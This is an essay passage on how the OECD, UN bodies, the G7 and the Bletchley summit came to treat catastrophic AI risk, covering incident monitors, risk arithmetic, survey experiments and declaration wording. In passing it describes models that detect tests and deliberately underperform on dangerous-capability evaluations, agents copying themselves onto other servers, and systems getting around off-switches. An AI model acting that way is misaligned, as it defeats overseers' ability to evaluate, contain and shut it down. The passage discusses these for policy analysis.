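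In practice, language models do the first sorting of reported events. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a commercial service processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event. One OpenAI model discards events that seem irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. About 1,000 AI-related events a day yield around 10 entries, though the same page also gives an average of 30. The OECD acknowledges that the monitor probably captures only some of what happens.

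A hazard therefore enters the monitor only if journalists hear about it. If a company finds a dangerous ability in an unreleased model and tells nobody, the monitor will have no entry for it. The OECD plans to accept reports from the public and to add court rulings, which would help with some of these gaps.

The form for those reports still suits familiar harms best. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) selects 29 criteria from 88 found in four existing resources, including the OECD's portal on product recalls. A person filing a report can classify an event as anything from a hazard to a disaster and give the number of deaths or the financial loss. None of the criteria covers how likely a hazard was to become a disaster, or how many people it might have harmed.

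OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorted the monitor's entries into 14 themes, such as child safety and cyberattacks, and tracked each theme's share of coverage. A conference presentation, *AI incidents analysis and trends* (2026), reported that incidents were rising in number but remained a stable share of all AI-related events. Such trends help in judging whether common problems are growing faster than news about AI, but they don't show how large a worst-case event that hasn't happened yet could be.

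A short calculation shows how little a clean record proves. Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe is p every year, and one year does not affect the next. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe is then (1 − p)^10. With p at 26%, this is still about 5%, so by the usual statistical standard a quiet decade rules out only annual risks above roughly a quarter. In reality p would change as AI became more capable, which makes the old years an even poorer guide. (Nobody would be left to file a report on human extinction.)

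### Unlikely harms on a very large scale

The main argument for acting without a record of past cases comes from ordinary risk management. Price (2024) argues in *Big bang, low bar* that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it has to be before people can safely ignore it. He cites the philosopher Heather Douglas's comparison of emergency rooms, which treat many people who turn out not to be having a heart attack because missing a real one is so dangerous, with criminal courts, which let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. When AI principles were drafted, the people who alleged a danger had to prove it, as in a court. Price thinks that for extinction, the burden of proof should fall on those who want to dismiss the danger.

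An invented example shows what is at stake. Suppose faulty medical software kills 200 people a year, and a safety programme would halve that, saving 100 lives. A second programme would cut by a tenth the annual chance of an AI-assisted pandemic that kills 50 million people. Its value depends on how likely the pandemic is:

| Annual chance of the pandemic | Expected deaths per year | Expected lives saved per year |
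|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 5,000 | 500 |
| 1 in 50,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 50 | 5 |

If the chance is 1 in 50,000, the two programmes save the same number of lives on average. If it is higher, the pandemic programme saves more, even though in almost every year it would appear to have achieved nothing. An official who rejects it on these grounds has to be confident that the chance is lower than 1 in 50,000, and no incident database could provide that confidence.

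Critics reply that nobody can know the number in the first column. Price answers that such uncertainty is common in risk management. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, NASA's managers were aiming for a catastrophic failure rate of 1 in 100,000, while engineers estimated the real rate at about 1 in 100. NASA had no large trials to establish the real rate, but still had to decide whether to launch.

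The comparison has limits, some of which Price concedes. The engineers who warned against the launch had designed the seals that failed, and they could name the fault and the temperature at which it would occur. In 2019, researchers worried about AGI had no design to inspect. They also couldn't say how much any proposed rule would reduce the danger, so the "tenth" in the example is as much a guess as the probability. In their 2018 draft, the EU experts asked only for research into risks they called perhaps very unlikely, and such a request was much easier to defend than a ban.

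Another worry, which philosophers call Pascal's mugging, is that this reasoning could justify anything, since anyone can allege a tiny chance of an enormous loss. Price replies that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. That is true of the 5% in the survey, but the reply will not convince someone who distrusts such surveys.

The other main objection is that attention is limited. The OECD's expert group met only four times, so discussing AGI would have left less time for discrimination. A 2023 *Nature* editorial similarly urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI already posed risks. In *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, a humanities scholar said that the vivid stories in books by Tegmark and Bostrom made AGI very easy to talk about, but that this did not make it the greatest risk.

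Price accepts that time and money are limited but thinks governments should plan for present and future risks together, partly because today's decisions about technology restrict later ones. Some measures address both kinds of risk. For example, independent testing before release can find bias in a hiring program and dangerous biological knowledge in a chatbot, although different specialists would have to design the tests.

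### Testing the distraction argument

Hoes and Gilardi tested part of the objection about attention in three online survey experiments in 2024, involving 10,800 people. Participants were assigned to one of four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short introductions on a single topic: AI as a threat to humanity's existence, its immediate harms, or its benefits. The fourth group read no headlines. They used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the tone consistent across topics.

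Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each outcome, how likely the outcome was within ten years, and how large its impact would be. The table gives the effect of reading the existential headlines, compared with reading none. An asterisk marks effects that remained statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi adjusted for testing many hypotheses.

| | Study 1, February | Study 2, May | Study 3, June |
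|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 3,000 in the US | 1,500 in the US, 1,500 in the UK | 4,800 in the US |
| Capability to cause existential harm (scale of 1 to 5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| Capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The existential headlines made people somewhat more worried about existential risk but did not consistently make them less worried about immediate harm. In Study 2, readers of these headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, which would suggest distraction, but the difference narrowly missed significance after the adjustment. The effect did not reappear in the larger Study 3. In every group of that study, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more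 likely to do so.

This is good evidence against the strong claim that a few stories about extinction make the public stop caring about bias or job losses. It is weaker evidence about international organizations. Committees have limited meeting time, so one risk can displace another more easily on their agendas than in a person's mind. The participants were members of the public who answered soon after reading a handful of headlines, whereas officials hear the same arguments for years.

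Public opinion may have pushed officials towards near-term harms in any case. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for advocacy and campaign organizations, argue that warnings of extinction have not produced sustained public action. They think people become more concerned when they hear about jobs, relationships and mental health than about extinction, partly because people avoid thinking about death and find exponential growth hard to grasp.

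### Evidence that may come too late

The 2026 report of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI describes an "evidence dilemma". Governments need evidence to make good decisions about AI, but AI develops faster than researchers can study it, so by the time the evidence exists, it may be too late to act. The panel calls the dilemma serious but "not insurmountable", and recommends measures such as better tests and continued monitoring after release.

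A government that waits for clear test results also risks receiving falsely reassuring ones. Companies design most of the safety tests for their own models and decide which results to share. Some models can detect when they are being tested, and might deliberately perform worse in tests of dangerous abilities.

Acting early can also go wrong. If governments had written rules for an imagined superintelligence in 2019, those rules might have fitted today's chatbots badly, and firms would still have had to follow them. This was a good reason to avoid detailed rules at that stage but a much weaker reason to avoid the subject, since governments could have asked for research and regular reviews without guessing what future systems would look like.

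The OECD reasonably put bias, privacy and product safety first in May 2019. People were already suffering harms in these areas, and governments knew of ways to reduce them. Leaving out catastrophe entirely was harder to justify, though understandable. The OECD's members had admitted in the same text that future applications of AI might be hard to foresee, and they could easily have added a sentence asking governments to watch for severe or irreversible harm.

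UNESCO's omission in November 2021 is harder to defend. GPT-3, which OpenAI had released the year before, could attempt many tasks that nobody had specifically trained it to do. This weakened the assumption that AI would stay confined to narrow jobs, though it did not prove that a catastrophe was coming. UNESCO's members had also invoked the precautionary principle for AI's environmental effects, so they did not always insist on scientific certainty.

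## What brought catastrophic risk onto the agenda in 2022 and 2023

In November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union agreed that the most capable AI models could do catastrophic harm, although the evidence for this was still indirect. Many people attribute this agreement to OpenAI's release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Scientists also issued public warnings, companies and wealthy donors lobbied, some officials were already interested, and the British government wanted to host a summit. These causes overlapped, but their timing limits what each can explain.

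| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 2021 | The British government says it takes the possibility of AGI seriously |
| 20 October 2022 | OECD staff convene specialists on extreme AI risks |
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| 22 March 2023 | The Future of Life Institute calls for a pause in training the most powerful models |
| 24 May 2023 | Prime Minister Rishi Sunak discusses existential threats with the heads of three AI companies |
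| 30 May 2023 | Scientists and company heads publish a statement on extinction |
| 7 June 2023 | Sunak announces a summit on AI safety |
| 1–2 November 2023 | Governments meet at Bletchley Park |

### Officials who were already interested

British ministers wrote about AGI in the *National AI Strategy* more than a year before ChatGPT was released. They put the effects of existing systems first but took "the firm stance" that governments should watch how the technology developed and take the possibility of AGI seriously. They added that concern about systems that do not share human aims extended beyond the fringes of the field. Two months later, Britain and the other members of UNESCO adopted a recommendation that does not mention AGI, so a government's interest in the subject did not necessarily appear in the international texts it agreed to.

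OECD staff held the closed workshop on extreme risks about six weeks before ChatGPT came out, so ChatGPT cannot have started that work, though it may well have sped it up. The OECD's *AI Futures* lists two discussions on the long-term future of AI in 2022, both before ChatGPT's release, and six between March and November 2023.

Many researchers were also worried about catastrophic risk before ChatGPT came out. Druzin and colleagues cite a survey published in August 2022, three months before the release, in which over a third of AI researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war.

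ChatGPT gave officials a system they could try. Scholefield and colleagues credit it with prompting an unprecedented wave of policy responses. In March 2023, an OECD conference on AI and work included a session called *The shifting landscape of AI*. In the programme, the organizers called the new tools "a wake-up call for many" and mentioned worries about existential risks (OECD, 2023). The speaker was Stuart Russell, whom officials might have considered an odd choice for a labour conference a few years earlier because he had long argued that advanced AI could be dangerous. Germany's labour ministry gave opening remarks.

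But ChatGPT also made disinformation and job losses more vivid, so its release better explains why governments paid more attention to AI than why some of them focused on catastrophe.

### Two public warnings

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It also asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. More than 31,000 people signed it, but the laboratories did not pause.

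The letter combined familiar concerns with extreme ones. Its signatories asked whether people should let machines flood the media with propaganda, automate all jobs, or "risk loss of control of our civilization". They wanted new systems to be proven safe beyond a reasonable doubt, and a footnote cited the OECD's 2019 principle on unreasonable safety risks as legal precedent. The OECD principles aren't binding, so calling one "legal precedent" overstated its status. But the footnote shows that campaigners could apply the principle to catastrophic risk without rewording it.

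The second warning, a single sentence reproduced in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and places that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Professors from Chinese universities and a former president of Estonia also signed, but no leader of Meta did.

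The sentence proposed no remedy, so people who disagreed about a pause could all sign it. In *Statement on AI Extinction*, an announcement on the forum LessWrong, the organizers said they hoped to bring extinction "further into the overton window", the range of ideas that mainstream opinion takes seriously. In September 2023 Oliver Dowden, Britain's deputy prime minister, repeated the sentence almost word for word to the UN General Assembly.

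### How Britain came to host a summit

On 29 March 2023, a week after the date on the pause letter, the British government published its plans for AI regulation. It promised to "avoid heavy-handed legislation which could stifle innovation" (quoted in Philadelphia Inquirer, 2023). The government kept this promise about legislation, but within ten weeks Sunak was asking other countries to meet about AI's most serious risks.

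On 24 May Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. They discussed risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats", according to the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023). The extinction statement came out six days later, so it cannot have introduced him to the subject. All three company heads signed it, so its influence is hard to separate from that of their companies.

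A week after the statement, Sunak announced the summit. The UK government's *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) cites the experts' warning among its reasons. It also says that leaving the EU let Britain act "more quickly and agilely" and that the AI sector employed 50,000 people. The heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic provided supportive quotes, and Palantir, an American data company, announced a European headquarters in Britain. ITV News' *UK to host first global summit on AI safety, Rishi Sunak announces* (2023) reported that Sunak hoped for a global AI regulator based in Britain.

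National ambition was part of the plan from the start. The concern about safety may still have been sincere, since ministers had written about AGI in 2021, when the subject brought them little attention.

### Who was invited and what the agenda left out

By starting a new forum, Britain avoided most of the obstacles that had kept catastrophic risk out of earlier texts. It could choose the participants and did not need an existing committee to accept the subject. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists as confirmed attendees 27 governments besides the host, 46 bodies from academia and civil society, 40 companies and other industry participants, and seven multilateral organizations. The OECD, UNESCO, the ITU and the Council of Europe came as guests. The list omitted Russia but included China, even though Sunak had stressed the role of "likeminded allies" when he announced the summit.

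The summit's introduction, *AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), set out two main risks. One was misuse, such as using AI to help carry out a biological attack or a cyberattack. The other was loss of control over advanced systems. Britain left bias, misinformation and mass automation to "the existing international processes", naming the OECD and the Council of Europe among the bodies already working on other AI harms. This division of labour was more convincing than the one European governments had proposed at the ITU in 2022, because other bodies were clearly working on the subjects Britain left out.

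The British government also published its own evidence. Its *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously* lists a discussion paper on frontier AI, a report that drew on intelligence assessments, and a set of scenarios up to 2030. Few international secretariats could have used intelligence material. The UK government's *Frontier AI* names the discussion paper's reviewers, including Paul Christiano, who works on keeping advanced AI under control, and Arvind Narayanan, a prominent critic of exaggerated claims about AI.

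Participants at the AI Safety Summit raised subjects that had been excluded from its agenda. At one roundtable they described AI's effects on society as "an existential threat to democracy", according to the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023). Its *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) records calls to tackle current harms with the same energy and urgency as frontier risks.

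Some participants also wanted much stricter rules than the governments were ready to accept. They suggested that governments might presume a model is dangerous until its developer proves otherwise, or test it early in training. They also discussed an off-switch that could not fail for AI in critical infrastructure. The chair listed these ideas for later summits.

### The wording of the Declaration

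*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) says the most capable models have the potential to cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". The governments were particularly concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They also mentioned "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", a cautious way of saying that systems might not do what people want. They did not use the words "extinction" or "existential".

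The governments accompanied this sentence with reassurances. They called fairness, privacy and bias "critically important" and promised to help close the development gap. They agreed to act against frontier risks "as appropriate", and some form of "as appropriate" or "where appropriate" occurs five times in a fairly short text. Countries could classify risks according to national circumstances. Although the declaration was written outside the existing organizations, it refers five times to working through existing forums.

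The Bletchley Declaration mostly commits governments to research and further meetings. They resolved to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to support a network of researchers. They said developers of unusually powerful systems had "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety but set no penalty for ignoring it.

### Why both the United States and China signed

Neither government had to change its policies. The text recommended a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach, which suited Washington. Two days before the summit, President Biden had signed an executive order that, as Scholefield and colleagues note, required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The US government had therefore already accepted at home that the largest models needed special attention.

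China probably had different reasons. It does not belong to the OECD or the G7, and its diplomats had complained in July about exclusive clubs. At Bletchley, China could join an early discussion of frontier AI. The Declaration's references to national circumstances and developing countries also matched what China's delegate had told the Security Council. Some Chinese scientists shared the concern about extinction, although their signatures did not commit their government.

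The two governments also had a common interest in stopping terrorists and criminals from using AI to make weapons, and a rule against helping a terrorist make a pathogen does not limit either country's army. *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, from the American think tank CSIS, describes biosecurity as an area of common focus in international governance.

Fewer countries cooperated on the summit's second day, when the subject was testing. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries and the EU as working with developers on tests of new models. It does not list China or the Chinese companies on the guest list, Alibaba and Tencent. Many governments could accept a warning about catastrophe, but giving other states access to unreleased models required far more trust.

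### The G7's Hiroshima Process

The G7, a group of seven wealthy democracies, had been working on the same models since its summit in Hiroshima in May 2023. Two days before Bletchley, it published guiding principles and a voluntary code of conduct for organizations that develop advanced AI. Under the code, developers should look for dangers such as models that copy themselves or help with chemical or biological weapons, as well as bias and threats to democracy. G7 members also planned projects on disinformation and election integrity.

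The G7's code shows that an existing forum could cover both near-term harms and catastrophic risk within six months. The code came out before the Bletchley summit, so the summit cannot be the only reason catastrophic risk entered intergovernmental texts. But the G7 needed agreement among only seven countries, which did not include China.

### The International AI Safety Report

On the second day at Bletchley, the participating countries backed a report on the state of the science, and Britain commissioned Bengio to lead it. The first full *International AI Safety Report* came out in January 2025. According to the page references in Scholefield and colleagues' review, the report had nearly forty pages on wider problems such as the labour market, the environment and global inequality.

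The second edition of the International AI Safety Report was published on 3 February 2026. More than 100 experts contributed, and Bengio and colleagues had full discretion over the content. On the UN climate panel, by contrast, governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line. The AI experts can therefore report a disputed danger without negotiating the wording with governments, but governments can more easily say that the findings do not represent their views.

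The 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report covers what general-purpose AI can do, what risks are emerging, and how well people can manage them. It makes no specific policy recommendations, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. The law firm Trowers & Hamlins says the report has a narrower focus than before, on "emerging risks" from the most advanced systems. The experts concluded that safety practices were not keeping up with the technology, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

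The International AI Safety Report, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, had a continuing mandate and kept its focus on advanced AI. The summits after Bletchley moved away from that focus, as each summit's agenda depended on its host.

### From safety to action to impact

South Korea hosted the second summit in May 2024 and added innovation and inclusion to the agenda. The chair at Bletchley had referred to the third, in France, as another "AI Safety Summit", but France held it in Paris in February 2025 as the AI Action Summit. India called its meeting in New Delhi a year later the AI Impact Summit, the name used in PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026).

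| | Bletchley, November 2023 | Paris, February 2025 | New Delhi, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title | AI Safety Summit | AI Action Summit | AI Impact Summit |
| Main agenda | Misuse and loss of control of frontier AI | AI in the public interest, work, innovation and culture, trust, global governance | Seven themes, including skills, access to computing resources, science, economic development, and safe and trusted AI |
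| Signatories | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States, China and Britain | About 60, including China and India, but not the United States or Britain | More than 80 countries, including the United States and China |

In the Paris statement, governments praised the earlier summits' work on safety but did not repeat the warning about catastrophic harm. They singled out the risk to the integrity of information for continued work. The rest of the statement was mostly about access, sustainability and closing digital divides, subjects that had dominated the General Assembly's resolutions the year before.

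The United States and Britain had different reasons for not signing the statement. Vice President JD Vance told the Paris summit that excessive regulation could kill a transformative industry. The British government thought the statement covered serious risks too little, complaining that it lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal well enough with national security.

Days later Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias, a near-term harm. The institute kept working on weapons and cyberattacks, so in one respect the change increased its focus on safety, though many people took the new name as a retreat from it.

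The United States signed the New Delhi declaration at the same summit where its delegate, Michael Kratsios, rejected global governance of AI. It could do both because the declaration was voluntary. More governments signed than at Bletchley, but they agreed to a much broader and less alarming agenda.

The change of hosts explains much of the shift away from catastrophic risk. France wanted to attract investment and had a leading AI company of its own, Mistral. India wanted developing countries to have better access to AI. Britain had created a forum without a permanent secretariat or a fixed mandate, so it could put catastrophic risk first in 2023 but could not stop later hosts from changing the priority.

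### Did companies and donors set the agenda?

Critics accused companies of promoting fears about future AI to protect their existing products. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus*, Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, called "frontier model" an "undefinable moving-target term" that left existing models out of regulation. In September 2023, the British government renamed its Foundation Model Taskforce the Frontier AI Taskforce.

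*Nature*'s editors made a similar argument about money in an editorial that Price quotes. They wrote that the image of an all-powerful machine "works to the advantage of tech firms" because it attracts investment and weakens the case for regulation. The accusation is somewhat plausible, since a company that says its product could endanger humanity is also advertising the product's power.

The critics are right that the companies had exceptional access. Three of their leaders met the prime minister two weeks before he announced the summit, and two of them endorsed it in his press release. Judging by the government's announcements, researchers who study discrimination did not get a comparable meeting. But the government invited some of their organizations to Bletchley, including the AI Now Institute and Joy Buolamwini's Algorithmic Justice League.

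The companies did not share one position, however. Meta's leaders did not sign the extinction statement, and the pause letter asked every leading laboratory to stop its most valuable work. Its signatories also wrote that such decisions "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders". The letter does not seem intended to help OpenAI.

Warnings of catastrophe did not reliably weaken regulation. Biden's order and the EU's AI Act both placed extra duties on developers of the largest models. In California, a 2024 bill would have required developers to guard against catastrophic harm, but OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The companies could have supported the bill if they had wanted governments to act on catastrophic risk. A critic could answer that their opposition proves the point, because companies were willing to discuss extinction until lawmakers tried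 to regulate it. This narrower criticism fits the evidence better, but it concerns weak laws and gives no reason to think the risk is imaginary.

Donors may have had a slower influence. *Global existential risks* (2023), by the Canadian government foresight unit Policy Horizons Canada, says that technology billionaires and the effective altruism movement gave existential risk momentum. Effective altruists try to use evidence to do as much good as possible, and some give priority to preventing extinction. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of research on AI risk, was on the Bletchley guest list. Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors on such causes, sent someone to the OECD's October 2022 workshop.

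The timing does not suggest that new funding caused the change. FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder was a major funder of work on catastrophic risk, collapsed in November 2022, the month ChatGPT was released. The Canadian unit wrote in May 2023 that controversies over donors might reduce the field's influence, but within weeks the subject was being discussed at Downing Street.

Older donations probably mattered more. They had paid for institutes and careers over many years, so governments had specialists to invite when they started asking about extreme risks. They had also made officials more likely to hear from people who took extinction seriously than from equally worried people without research budgets, such as some trade unionists.

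Price replies that people often attack the motives of those who bring unwelcome news, and that decision-makers should ignore such attacks unless they bear on whether the advice is credible. He co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk with Jaan Tallinn, so he has a stake in the dispute, but his point also applies to the critics' warnings. Officials should not dismiss a warning about biased software because a rival company paid for the study, or one about loss of control because a billionaire did. In both cases they need tests by people whom the funder does not control. In 2023 AI companies still held most of the information such tests required, and the independent testing they agreed to at Bletchley was voluntary.

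## How the OECD and the UN took up catastrophic risk

When Britain put frontier risks on the Bletchley agenda, it left bias, misinformation and job losses to the existing organizations. But between 2023 and 2026, the OECD and the UN also took up dangers that they had left out of their earlier texts on AI. The OECD did this through its foresight staff, and the UN through bodies of outside experts. The published texts often covered these dangers less fully than the specialists' discussions had.

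### The OECD plans for AGI

In 2023 the OECD's AI staff and its Strategic Foresight Unit, which had run the closed workshop on extreme risks the previous October, created the Expert Group on AI Futures. Its co-chairs were Stuart Russell; Francesca Rossi, who leads IBM's work on AI ethics; and Michael Schönstein, a German government official. In the group's concept note, the OECD reported a "broad consensus among experts that the possibility of AGI should be planned for". The experts also wanted AGI's risks reduced well before anyone developed it.

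The note was still milder than the workshop's summary. Participants in 2022 had agreed on "potential existential risks", but the note mentions neither existential nor catastrophic risk. Its list of possible dangers starts with bias, discrimination and surveillance. It comes closest to loss of control in a sentence about experts who worry whether increasingly general systems will be safe and share human values, but it does not explain why AGI might be dangerous.

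The group also had little formal power. It informally advised the working party on AI governance, which answers to the digital policy committee, and only the Council can adopt a Recommendation. A warning from the experts therefore had to go through three sets of government delegates before it could become an OECD standard.

In its March 2024 comments on a draft UN plan for governing AI, the OECD (2024) described the group's task as horizon scanning, or looking out for emerging AI risks that cross borders. It suggested that somebody from the UN Secretariat could join the group. The OECD credited the UN with expertise in human rights law and in helping countries build skills, and presented itself as the place for expert analysis. It also wanted any new horizon scanning to complement the International AI Safety Report and the summits. This would have avoided duplication but left much of the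 analysis of extreme risks to bodies with fewer members than the UN.

### Scoring 131 possibilities

From August 2023, OECD staff asked the group's members to score 43 possible risks, 21 benefits and 67 policy solutions from 0 to 10 on two scales. For importance, members weighed how large an effect might be and how probable it was. For actionability, they judged how much difference a group of like-minded countries could make over the next ten to twenty years, assuming the political will existed. The OECD used the two scores to sort the items into four categories:

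| | Low actionability | High actionability |
|---|---|---|
| High importance | Heightened attention needed | Policy opportunities |
| Low importance | Not high priority | Nice to have |

The importance scale suits catastrophic risk fairly well, because a very large harm can score highly even if it is unlikely, but the actionability scale suits it badly. A dangerous model could come from any country with a leading laboratory, so preventing loss of control might require cooperation between the United States and China, which few people consider like-minded. A member who believed this could have thought loss of control the most important risk and still given it a low score for actionability. Members noticed the general problem and asked the staff to explain that a low score meant action was difficult, not that the subject was a low priority.

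OECD staff built scenarios from items that were in the top fifth for importance and in the upper half of the actionability scale, so a risk with 9 for importance and 3 for actionability would have dropped out. They ended up with six undesirable futures, several of which could lead to a catastrophe, though none describes one: ungoverned high-risk models, a lack of technical tools for safety, frequent misuse by malicious people, an international race that lowers standards, benefits that reach only a few, and harmful concentrations of power.

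The members discussed early results in September 2023. They seemed to agree that governments should control dangerous models and limit concentrations of power, and that a complete ban on advanced AI would do harm. They agreed less on priorities. One wanted governments to put AI's broad effects on society before "narrower considerations on AI safety", and pointed out that the global South had very different needs. Another thought that safety work would help governments gain the ability to regulate at all. One member called comparisons between AI and nuclear technology misleading because AI's harms are invisible, and others replied that radiation is invisible too.

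Some members suspected that safety had scored well because people favour subjects they already know. If so, the ranking depended partly on who filled in the questionnaire. Officials in 2019 were more familiar with bias and privacy, so they could have favoured those subjects over catastrophic risk for a similar reason.

### The 2024 clause on switching AI off

The OECD's members revised their 2019 Recommendation at a ministerial meeting in May 2024. The safety principle now calls for mechanisms that let people override, repair or safely decommission AI systems that "risk causing undue harm or exhibit undesired behaviour". The new clause applies even when nobody has misused the system, and is the closest the OECD's members have come to addressing loss of control in a standard.

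They adopted a safeguard without describing the danger that had led people to ask for it. The revised text does not mention catastrophe, AGI or systems that might resist being switched off. "Undesired behaviour" could mean a chatbot that insults customers or an AI agent that copies itself onto other companies' servers. The clause also applies only "as appropriate", a phrase that governments had used freely at Bletchley.

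The principle's main weakness is that it assumes the off-switch will work. Safety researchers worry about systems capable enough to get around one. A developer could install a switch and report that it had followed the principle without testing whether the switch would stop a system that was trying to avoid being shut down.

Governments used the same revision to add near-term concerns, including the spread of false information and AI's environmental effects. The futures group, which had been working for less than a year, may have influenced the delegates, but by then the delegates had also seen ChatGPT and the Bletchley Declaration.

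### Ten risks and a biased hiring program

The group's work led to the OECD's *Assessing potential future artificial intelligence risks, benefits and policy imperatives*, published on 14 November 2024. The report sets out ten priority benefits, ten risks and ten policies. The abstract lists five of the risks: more sophisticated cyberattacks, manipulation and fraud, concentration of power, incidents in critical systems, and worsening inequality. It does not mention AI systems that pursue the wrong goals, the risk most closely connected to loss of control.

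That risk appears fourth, as "misaligned objectives", in the OECD's *AI's potential futures*, a summary for general readers. The summary explains that people find it hard to specify objectives that fully match what they want, and gives the example of a résumé-screening program that learns from past hiring decisions to repeat old patterns of discrimination. It then says that misalignment could have "possible catastrophic consequences" as AI becomes more autonomous and more embedded in society, but does not describe any.

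The example is accurate but incomplete. A program that copies past prejudice does what its training encouraged, not what its owner wanted, and safety researchers worry about the same kind of fault in more capable systems. The example also gives officials a problem they already know. But an employer who discovers the bias can switch the program off, and the program will do nothing to prevent it. The example leaves out the ability to resist correction, which could make a misaligned system catastrophic.

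The OECD had asked the group to consider AGI, yet the summary mentions it only as a benefit, in a speculative estimate that it could raise global economic output tenfold over several decades. The summary does not mention biological weapons, although governments at Bletchley had singled out biotechnology a year earlier. Other extreme outcomes are scattered through the list, including attacks on energy grids, the collapse of financial markets, failures of water or electricity supply, and authoritarian rule by people who control the most important AI systems.

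The recommended policies are stronger than the descriptions of risk. The OECD called for "red lines", the term that the EU expert group had removed from its guidelines, and wanted governments to ban uses of AI that could severely violate human rights or that people could easily misuse. It also wanted developers to have to disclose how they built and tested their models. It recommended that governments agree on safety standards that discourage races, and pay for research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend. But according to a disclaimer below the summary, the opinions are its authors' and do not necessarily reflect the official views of the OECD or its members.

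In 2025 and 2026 the OECD did more work on measurement. In February 2025 it launched a voluntary system for companies to report how they apply the G7's Hiroshima code. That June it published indicators comparing AI with nine kinds of human ability, each on a five-level scale, and in early 2026 it published scenarios for AI up to 2030. Together with the OECD's common format for reporting incidents, these tools could help governments notice that AI was approaching the full range of human abilities, but they do not require any government to act.

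### The advisory body's two reports

At first, the UN's AI advisory body discussed extreme risk more openly than the OECD did. In its interim report, it noted concern about "uncontrollable or uncontainable AI", including the possibility of a threat to humanity's existence (UN Secretary-General's AI Advisory Body, 2023). The concern appears at the end of a paragraph on autonomous weapons and police surveillance, with a parenthetical note that people disagree about whether and how to assess such threats.

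The members considered a complete list of AI risks "a fool's errand" and preferred to sort risks by who or what was vulnerable, under the headings of individuals, groups, society, the economy, ecosystems, and values. This method is useful because it makes officials ask who will suffer and who should answer for it. But it works best for harms that fall on some people more than others, such as children or migrants. Human extinction would not single out any group, and the body's lists of examples under these headings do not include loss of control.

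The members also cited the precautionary principle, writing that scientific uncertainty should not lead to "governance paralysis". Unlike UNESCO's members, they used it as a model for AI risks in general.

In September 2024, the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI left uncontrollable AI out of the risk section of its final report. The report mentions extinction near the end, as one of the fears members heard in their consultations, and uncontrollable AI shortly afterwards, in a passage about whether the world needs an international AI agency.

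The members did not recommend creating one. They thought nobody had yet made the case for an agency with powers to monitor, verify and enforce, and governments had shown little appetite for an expensive new organization. They also doubted that the International Atomic Energy Agency was a good model, since nuclear weapons are expensive and difficult to hide and AI weapons might be neither. But they listed signs that could justify thinking again:

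- the prospect that somebody will develop an uncontrollable or uncontainable AI system
- the use of systems that nobody can trace back to a person, company or government
- indications of superintelligence, which they did not see in existing systems

In one respect this gave uncontrollable AI more weight than in 2023, because it was now a reason for governments to consider a stronger institution. However, the members did not say how to measure these thresholds or who would declare that AI had crossed one. They left governments to decide whether to begin a formal process. They also warned that waiting for a threat to emerge might mean responding too late, which is a good argument against relying on such thresholds.

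### What 348 experts feared in May 2024

The advisory body's survey, the AI Risk Global Pulse Check, seems to support its near-term focus. Seven in ten respondents were concerned or very concerned that AI harms overall would become substantially more serious or widespread within 18 months. The results for nine of the 14 kinds of harm were:

| Kind of harm | Concerned or very concerned |
|---|---|
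| Damage to information, such as disinformation | 78% |
| Use of AI by states in armed conflict | 75% |
| Inequality from unequal control of AI | 74% |
| Malicious use by criminals, terrorists and other non-state groups | 72% |
| Discrimination, especially against marginalized communities | 67% |
| Use by states that harms individuals, such as mass surveillance | 65% |
| Harm to workers, such as unemployment | 52% |
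| Unintended autonomous actions by AI systems | 42% |
| Unintended interactions among AI systems | 38% |

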